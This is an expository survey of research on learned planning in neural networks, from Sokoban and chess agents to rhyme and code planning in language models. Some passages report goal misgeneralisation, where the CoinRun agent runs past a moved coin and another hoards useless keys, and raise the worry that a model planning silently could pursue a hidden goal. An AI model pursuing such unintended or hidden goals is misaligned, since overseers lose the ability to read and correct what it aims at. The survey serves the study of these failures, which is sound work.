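In Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The keeper cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. An agent that looks only one move ahead can make a level unsolvable long before that becomes apparent.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on levels with four boxes and four targets. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step. The training was model-free, and they gave the agent no rules, simulator or search procedure, only a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory has the same grid layout as the board, and the network updates it three times before each move.

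Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, their agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen before. A rival design with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent.

The agent showed all of these signs. On levels with seven boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. Larger networks memorised sooner in the clock-arithmetic experiments, but here the larger network also did about three times as much computation per move, which may have made a general method easier to learn. To test whether extra thinking time helped, the researchers made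 the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit of extra steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent no longer needed the time. The agent also often paused on its own before acting.

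All this evidence is behavioural, and something other than planning might explain it. For instance, a recurrent network could need a few steps to process a complicated board.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of an agent of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition is close to the one used for the ring of five rooms and doesn't require a separate world model.

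They guessed that the agent would store its plans square by square. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. If a box has to go two squares right and then two squares down, a complete plan for the box would have "right" on the first two squares of its path, "down" on the next two and "never" on the target.

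Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for the square in question. It still did far better than a probe given the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own future moves. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap.

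The arrows also showed routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels a short route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. In others the agent changed which target a box was heading for. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, though the examples were selected. In a test over 1,000 levels, the agent was made to stay idle for five steps while the network updated its memory fifteen times. The routes matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those steps, which supports the idea that the plans improve with computation. The agent also formed plans in levels where walls appeared and disappeared during play, which resembles the blocked-route test.

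To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long path for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short path. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively. In the successful cases the agent still solved the level, so the edit had changed its plan but not its goal.

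Bush and colleagues also compared saved versions of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode plans in a version, the more extra levels it solved when given time to think. Both measures rise during training, so this correlation would be weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the intervention results.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) later gave a group of AI agents the trained agent and the research question, but not the original paper's results or web access. Over three runs, the AI agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings, mostly those from probes, but did not find that the trained agent searches from both ends. This is only a modest check on the original paper, because Chung worked on both papers and the language models may have been trained on the first.

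### How the weights build a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the procedure to individual weights. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square on the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent planned moves. A high number on a square in a "right" channel represents a plan to push a box on that square to the right.

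A route begins when some weights respond to the picture of the board by placing a few positive numbers beside boxes and targets. Small grids of weights called plan-extension kernels then copy each number to the next square along. One set extends routes forward from the boxes, and another extends them backward from the targets. Kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

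Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers in the channels. The kernels also carry these back along the route, which erases its last few squares and lets an alternative route grow. If two routes for the same box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. When two boxes must cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels store the later move.

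The kernels contain part of a map, because they link each move to the change of position it causes, and the negative numbers mark moves that walls block. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not show whether an agent uses the map its policy encodes. The Sokoban agent uses the part in its kernels, although its training was model-free.

Erasing the path channels' stored values before each update reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the values in the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing those in 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The agent had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a forty-by-forty level when the researchers strengthened the plan-extension kernels by a factor of 1.4. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks of the same design.

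The values the agent uses to plan differ slightly from the reward it was trained on. The reward function subtracts a little for every step, but the values in the path channels do not fall as a route gets longer. The agent favours short routes because they connect a box to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and describe the difference between its learned values and the reward as benign.

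The agent's goal comes from the weights that recognise target squares. The targets were in different places in every training level, so the agent had to read their positions from the board, and anyone who designs a level can change where it pushes the boxes. But the network has no input for requesting a different kind of goal, such as lining the boxes up along a wall.

### Looking ahead in chess

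Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position once to pick a move, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2,600.

The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only to a player who has foreseen the rook move.

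Leela's network stores separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test which squares matter. They made a slightly altered board on which the winning move no longer worked, took the activations for a single square from it, and put them into the network while it was processing the original board. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing the same for the most important unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

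One component of the network often carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the current move. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the later move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

These results show that the network computes a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network works this way in every position. Planning also involves comparing alternatives, which Cruz (2025) tested in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* on 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect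 if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were faint at that distance and the effects differed greatly between types of position.

The network learned from a planner, whereas the Sokoban agent learned only from rewards. During training, the network's choice of moves had to match the results of a search through future positions.

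### When the network finds the winning move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read the move the chess network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but then lost that rank. They collected 8,648 such puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The look-ahead was still present, as information about the later move affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe could read that information with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

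Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Using standard measures such as king safety, Sandmann and colleagues found that the early and middle layers favour attack, while the late layers shift towards safety. They then altered the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 and failed 129 that it had solved before.

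The tendency towards safe moves did not come from a mistake in the training objective. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. They suggest that the network learned caution from the ordinary games in its training data, where caution is sensible, and also applies it in rare positions where caution is wrong. On puzzles the network solves, the last layer improves its play.

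This looks more like habit, in Dolan and Dayan's sense, than a preference for safety that overrides a plan, although it does persist from one position to the next. The network also predicts the result of the game, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles it predicted a better chance of winning after the correct move, the sacrifice, than after the move it played. Finding a plan inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour, and a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to plan.

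### Foraging with a memory

In Sokoban and chess, an agent can see the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) placed recurrent, model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only a 9-by-11 window of this landscape. It has to sleep, find cows and lakes, and avoid predators, and it earns reward by keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half. Each arena is new, and the network's weights stay fixed during the tests, so an agent can learn the layout only through its memory.

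The agents first explored in widening loops from their starting point and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. They preferred to revisit places where they had eaten less often and met fewer predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour without an explicit world model. An agent without recurrent memory did much worse.

The absence of a world model needs qualification because, in some experiments, the researchers also trained the network to report its position relative to the starting point, which is direct training in part of a map. Without that training, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. The behaviour also fits simpler explanations than planning. An agent could remember which places had been good and head for the best one without predicting what would follow. The researchers also tested whether the network's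 internal state predicts the agent's future positions, but a fixed habit can make those positions predictable too. The Sokoban evidence is stronger because Bush and colleagues changed the stored route and the agent followed the new one.

### Maps that wait for a goal

The agents described so far learned to act by pursuing a reward, so their skills and goals developed together. A designer can separate the two by training a network only to predict the effects of actions, then giving it a goal after training. The rats in the latent-learning experiments seem to have learned in a similar way.

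In *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an existing image network, left unchanged, turns each camera picture into a set of numbers, z. A second network learns from recorded movements to predict the next z from recent pictures and actions. The recordings can come from any behaviour, and nothing in them marks an outcome as good or bad.

To use the system, a person gives it a picture of the desired result. The program tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and scores each by

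C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final state, ẑ_T, and the state in the goal picture, z_g. It keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, tries variations on them, and repeats this until it has a good one. Then it acts, looks again and makes a new plan. A different picture changes z_g and nothing else.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of task with random goals, including mazes, pushing a block, moving a robot arm and gathering loose particles into a square. On the hardest tasks, it improved on the success of earlier methods by an average of 45 per cent. Many of those methods also train the world model to predict rewards, which ties it to particular tasks. Zhou and colleagues' method also did better than earlier ones when maze layouts and block shapes varied within a family of tasks.

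*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used the same division on real robots, with much broader data. The researchers first trained a network of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict a learned summary of those parts instead of their exact appearance, so it could ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Internet video doesn't record actions in a form a robot could use, so the researchers froze this network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The second network learned to predict the next summary from the arm's position and action.

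The researchers then installed the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, using pictures of the goal and of intermediate steps, without any reward or further training. Meta, the company behind most of the work, reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent on this task.

Both systems show that a learned map can serve goals that played no part in its training, and in V-JEPA 2 most of the map came from broad data. But people wrote the search procedure and the rule that scores each plan. The result confirms that people can build a planner without fixing its goal in advance, as in *Endotaxis*. It leaves open what happens when a single network learns prediction, planning and the goal together. The goal must also be a picture, and a picture can't easily express an instruction such as "don't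 spill anything on the way". For the robot tasks, people also had to supply the intermediate pictures.

### When the coin moved

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and four colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that learned skill and goal together. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training.

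The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still jumped over the pits and avoided the monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from the ordinary failure, in which an agent can no longer act competently when conditions change.

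The agent could not have learned from its training which goal its designers intended, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. More varied training also helped the networks that learned shop prices or copied words.

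Other games gave similar results. In one, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Collecting keys had become a goal, though it had only been a means to the reward. Soares expects capable systems to acquire wants in much the same way, from whatever happened to accompany success.

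The CoinRun agent's behaviour could come from a habit of moving right while dodging obstacles, so it does not show that the agent planned, or even that it represented the end of the level as a place to reach. This is another example of the planner-reward problem. Examining the inside of the network may help distinguish between these explanations when behaviour cannot.

### A mouse with two targets

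In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and five colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right corner region. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network had learned at least two goals, and it pursued one or the other depending on the maze's layout.

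Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked where the cheese was. Writing a high value for another square into these channels sometimes drew the mouse towards that square, without retraining the network or putting cheese there. They concluded that the network represents its goal in several places at once, and that the mouse's tendency to head for the corner did not depend on the cheese.

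This experiment is the most direct evidence on whether a goal can be separated from the skill that serves it when nobody designed them as separate parts. In the maze network they were partly separable. The channels held a position, and when that position was changed, the rest of the network could steer towards the new one. The same intervention in the Sokoban agent would add a false target and let the routes form without further editing, whereas Bush and colleagues edited the routes.

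The agents differ in how much their goals varied during training, and this seems to explain much of how easily people could redirect them afterwards:

| System | Goals in training | Effect of a new goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 | None | A new picture redirects the planner |
| Sokoban agent | Targets in new places in every level | Plans lead to wherever the targets are |
| Maze network | Cheese always near one corner | Moving the cheese, or editing its channels, works some of the time |
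| CoinRun agent | Coin always at the right-hand end | The agent often runs past a moved coin |

The comparison is suggestive at best, because the systems also differ in design, task and training method. The CoinRun result is firmer, because the researchers changed only the coin's position in training and the behaviour changed with it. It implies that varying the goals in training would make a system easier to redirect, but only in the respects that vary. The Sokoban agent, for example, was trained with targets in thousands of places, but its task was always to cover them with boxes.

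All the agents that learned from reward were trained on one game at a time, which limits what they can show about preferences. The CoinRun agent's tendency to head for the right-hand end persisted from level to level, though no designer asked for it. But a standing preference has to persist across tasks, and this agent had only one. Testing whether it favours the right-hand end for its own sake would require giving it another task.

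## Plans inside language models

A language model continuing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on a word it has not written yet, since "accountant" needs "an" and "bookkeeper" needs "a". Training on text scores only the prediction of the next token, but people choose their words with later ones in mind, so a model that predicts their text well may have to work out what comes later in a sentence. The Sokoban and chess networks computed later moves before making the first one. A language model would do something similar if it chose a later word first and then chose the words before it to fit.

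### Reading a later word and showing that it matters

Early studies looked for information about upcoming text. In 2023 Koyena Pal and four colleagues predicted later tokens from a model's internal states, though they did not call this planning. Zhichen Dong and four colleagues did use the word in 2025, when they asked models to write stories and trained probes that could predict a story's content from the activations on the prompt.

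Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that predicting a model's future tokens with a probe is not enough to show that the model plans. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

To check the story result, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, which Dong's team had also used, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and most continuations kept the original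 one. The model may have stored the choice at other tokens, which the swap did not change. But the sentences also showed little sign of preparation for a particular animal, since the words before "fox" in "a small, curious fox" would suit "cat" equally well.

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out, by two causal conditions. First, an internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later than the next token (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or idea (backward planning). For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets only the first condition, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

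### A rhyme prepared a line ahead

The two conditions follow *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, writes rhymes. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's calculations with many features, most of them inactive at any moment. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit", and researchers can turn it up or down.

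Anthropic, Haiku's developer, illustrates the result with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token that ends the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The comparison with a starving animal also disappeared, so the planned word had shaped the words before it as well as the ending.

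The researchers could also inject a word unrelated to the poem, such as "green", and the model produced it in place of a rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that such injections succeeded 70 per cent of the time across 25 poems. The injections worked only at the newline. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

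This is strong evidence of planning in these poems, because the intervention changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But Anthropic does not release the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same model. Later studies used open models, whose internals anyone can inspect.

### "A" or "an" in five sizes of model

Hanna and Ameisen traced the sentence about financial records through Qwen-3, an open family of models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their test contained 458 descriptions of occupations and objects, of which 105 called for "an" and the rest for "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they measured recall separately for each article, as the share of its cases that the model got right. All five models got more than 80 per cent of the "a" cases right. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion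 parameters got none of the "an" cases right. Recall on these cases rose with size in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, but only the 14-billion model passed 80 per cent.

A second task showed that the small models could work out an answer but failed to use it when choosing the words before it. If there were five dogs and four went away, a sentence beginning "Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. Small models wrote "are" and then gave the correct number, producing "there are 1 dog".

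The researchers used transcoders to find features for the later word in models that succeeded. When the 14-billion-parameter model processed text about financial records, features for "accountant" became active and activated others that promote "an". To test whether models relied on such features, the researchers set them to zero in sentences that a model had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In sentences that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention made much difference when the answer was "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

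The planned word acts mainly through intermediate features that select the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation that involves no preparation, in which the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, as a side effect of how the network represents that feature. They amplified the feature while holding all the others fixed, so that only its direct effect remained. Amplification then had a much weaker effect, and it lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

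A sceptic could also say that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, so choosing "an" is just the start of writing it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same pattern appears with "is" and "1", which hardly form a unit.

The 4-billion and 8-billion models seem to have an incomplete version of this mechanism. They had far fewer active features for the later word when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded. The largest model had many in both cases, and the smallest models rarely had any.

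The ability also varied by language. In Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, recall of the feminine "la" never passed 60 per cent, and interventions did little because few features for the coming noun were active. Chinese nouns take measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match in between about 20 and 52 per cent of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size.

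### Couplets in open models

To choose between "a" and "an", a model only has to plan the word that comes next, but a plan for a rhyme made at the newline has to guide a whole line. Qwen-3 14B found a full rhyme for about 60 per cent of the 985 first lines that Hanna and Ameisen gave it, but it seems to have written most of each second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to the approaching line break direct the model's attention (the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens) to the end of the first line, and the model then retrieves the sound it has to match.

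To test for a plan, the researchers steered the models by weakening the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different one. The 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers deleted the last word and had the steered model supply it again, it produced the new rhyme about equally often from the original line and the altered one.

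The researchers found some preparation over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word became active shortly before that word, as "night" did before the phrase "in the night". The researchers also amplified such features while models continued children's stories. In one story, a girl saw a cat "and started to follow it". Amplifying the "night" feature changed this to a cat "in the night", and amplifying "dream" often produced "recurring dream". Larger models adapted their phrasing more often, but even with Qwen-3 14B, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the amplified word, made sense and used phrasing that prepared for the word.

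Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a much stronger conclusion. They call this kind of planning universal, and report it in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer a model from rhymes in *-ing* to rhymes in *-ight*, they averaged its activations at the last word of 85 lines of each kind, and then added

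s = 1.5 × (average for *-ight* − average for *-ing*)

to the activations at the last word of a new line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With s added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line had prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word fitted the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the old one. Steering at the newline had a marked effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it gave similar results.

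In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the newline between rhyming lines in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the newline than from the words after it. But when they replaced the activations at the newline with those from a line that ended in a different word, Gemma 3 27B changed its rhyme in 67 per cent of attempts, and no other model did so in more than 7 per cent. Most models instead changed their rhyme when the replacement was made at the last word of the first line. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" produced the ending "someone would appear". The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the small sample cannot easily explain such a large gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other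 models.

Studies of the smaller Gemma 2 2B found no plan for the rhyme. Jacopin tried six standard methods on it, including steering vectors and swapped activations, and none redirected a rhyme. Steering vectors did work on another task, where the same kind of vector could change an answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39 per cent. Injecting transcoder features did redirect rhymes. In a poem whose last line began "And found a hidden passage", a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about one in 20 million to 46 per cent.

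However, the injection worked only at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the Claude result, but a correction in July 2026 states that the newline has no causal effect in the small models tested. An injection at the final token changes the very next word, leaving no words in between that could lead up to the rhyme, so it meets neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

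Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave a version of Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features that promote "habit" had no effect until the last word. At that point, features that respond to sounds and to compulsion, as in "had to grab", seem to have combined to select "habit". The researchers call this improvisation.

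### Why the rhyme studies disagree

The studies intervened at different places and asked different things of the words in between:

| Models | Where the change acts | Does the rhyme follow? | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | In 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in published examples |
| Qwen-3 8B and 14B | End of first line | About 40% of the time | No clear sign |
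| 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word of first line, in most | Nearly as often as the model rhymes unaided, in most | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | Newline | 67% of the time | Yes |
| 13 other open models, up to 70B | Newline | 0 to 7% of the time | No effect to test |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Token just before the rhyme | Yes, in the best cases | No words in between |

Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is much like editing the prompt, because that word contains the sound the second line has to match. If the second line then ends with a new rhyme, that shows that the model uses the first line's ending, which it must do to rhyme at all, but not when the model chose the rhyming word. The newline has no sound, so the model must have computed any information about the rhyme found there. An effect from changing the activations at the newline is therefore better evidence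 that the model chose the word in advance.

A model could still plan without storing anything at the newline, because it can read the first line again at every step. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism, that read the end of the first line throughout the second. They mostly affected word choice late in the second line. Copying these two heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four examples.

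Maar and colleagues found preparation in couplets, while Hanna and Ameisen mostly did not. Both teams tested Qwen-3, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement, but their tests of the intermediate words differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it supplied the missing last word. Strong steering might make the model end almost any line with the new rhyme, which would hide differences between lines. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering for this test. However, the model may complete a line about the evening with "light" because of the line's subject, even if it planned no rhyme. The earlier steering partly controls for this, since the first line stays the same and the averages cover many subjects. Neither test alone establishes how much Qwen-3 prepares its rhymes.

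The studies also differ in what they count as a plan. Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that promotes one specific later token, so they would miss a plan for a sound that several words share. Qwen-3 seems to represent rhymes roughly this way, with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Transcoders capture only part of what a network computes. Failing to find a plan with one of these tools is therefore weaker evidence against planning than a successful intervention is for it.

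The failure of six methods on Gemma 2 2B calls for the same caution. Jacopin originally concluded that planning could not be detected without a transcoder, but has since limited the claim to the methods tested, citing Maar and colleagues' success with simple steering. The two studies used different prompts, and Maar and colleagues searched for the most effective layer and position in each model. Jacopin later tested transcoder features at the newline and found no effect there either, so the simpler explanation is now that the model has no plan at that position.

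Model size matters but cannot fully explain the effect at the newline, since Llama 3.1 70B showed no effect there and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B did. Ma and Rui do not know which difference in design or training is responsible.

### Programs written towards a later token

A program offers more to plan for than a rhyme, because an early choice can commit all of the code to one method. Nainani and colleagues tested the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B on 60 short programming tasks that it solves. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it removed that token, changed the next token, and changed at least one token between the two.

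One task was to write Python code that sorts a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers 1. The model wrote a comma after the list's name, leaving room for an instruction to sort by item 1. When the researchers suppressed a feature that promoted "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

In another task, the model had to give the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. As the model wrote the opening bracket of the formula, a feature was already promoting the "2" near its end. Without that feature, the model used a simpler, incorrect method instead of the formula.

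The researchers could classify only 24 of the 60 tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In many of the others, the later token was already in the prompt, or suppression reduced the output to nonsense. Their criteria can also give false positives. In some cases a feature passed both tests but promoted one relevant token and nine unrelated to the task. The code examples are still useful because the small model that improvised its rhyme seems to have prepared several tokens ahead when the task called for it.

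### What text prediction alone can teach

Most of these experiments used post-trained models, so it is unclear whether planning comes from post-training or from predicting text. Hanna and Ameisen compared base and post-trained models in an appendix. On the choice between "a" and "an", the base models did slightly better, with higher recall of "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. On the choice between "is" and "are", only post-trained models reached high recall of "is", although the base models could also work out how many animals were left. They suggest that the difference comes from the training data, since articles before nouns are common in ordinary text, while post-training concentrates on mathematics.

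They did not trace the base models' internal features on these tasks, so the comparison shows what the models can do but not how they do it. Maar and colleagues provide some causal evidence for base models, which made up 11 of the 23 models they tested. In all 23, steering a question about an elephant towards a whale shifted the article from "an" towards "a" before the model named the animal. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, they did not rule out a direct effect of the steering on the article.

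Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma 2 2B on the 24 tasks they had classified. The base model solved all 11 tasks that the post-trained model had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that the post-trained model had solved by planning. The base model could not have scored higher overall, because the tasks were selected from those the post-trained model solved. The planning tasks may also be harder.

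In the pyramid task, the base model wrote a wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 5 for three layers instead of 10. It had features for the minus sign in that formula, but also for the "2" in the correct one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that post-training improves how models select plans but does not create the ability to make them.

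Text prediction therefore seems to be enough for some short plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it produces few long ones because a model's mistakes don't carry forward during training. If a base model wrongly predicts "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from a bad choice, so it should face more pressure to plan. None of these studies isolates that effect.

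### A target that the text sets

An agent that plans in the ring of five rooms compares where two routes lead before it chooses one. Latent planning requires less, since one target word that shapes the words before it is enough. Haiku came closest to a comparison when it had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline and used "habit" after researchers suppressed "rabbit". This shows that the model had two candidate words, but not that it worked out a line for each and chose the better one.

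The mechanisms also seem to be specific to their tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and they expect models to learn such skills one at a time, starting with those that most improve their predictions. These mechanisms do not look like a general planner that could take any goal, although larger models may have more of the components of one. Both studies found stronger planning in larger models, and today's leading systems are much more capable than any they tested.

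A planned word is a very small example of a supplied goal. The first line of a couplet sets the sound to match, and the planned word is no longer needed once the second line is complete. Researchers could also change the word from outside, as they did when they substituted "green". A standing preference would have to persist beyond the poem. Ending one line with "rabbit" doesn't suggest that a model has a preference for rabbits, but repeatedly adding them to unrelated recipes, business letters and computer programs would.

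Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning partly because a model that plans without writing anything down could pursue a hidden goal. Such a goal might never appear as a single word that researchers could trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion to the user, and tracing which internal features caused it. They note that few researchers have tried this.

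## Behavioural tests of planning and goal pursuit in language models

The models in the rhyme and code experiments prepared a few words ahead without writing down a plan. Users often need much longer plans, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test this kind of planning from a model's output alone, by setting a problem that takes many steps and checking whether the model's steps solve it.

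### Stacking blocks under unfamiliar names

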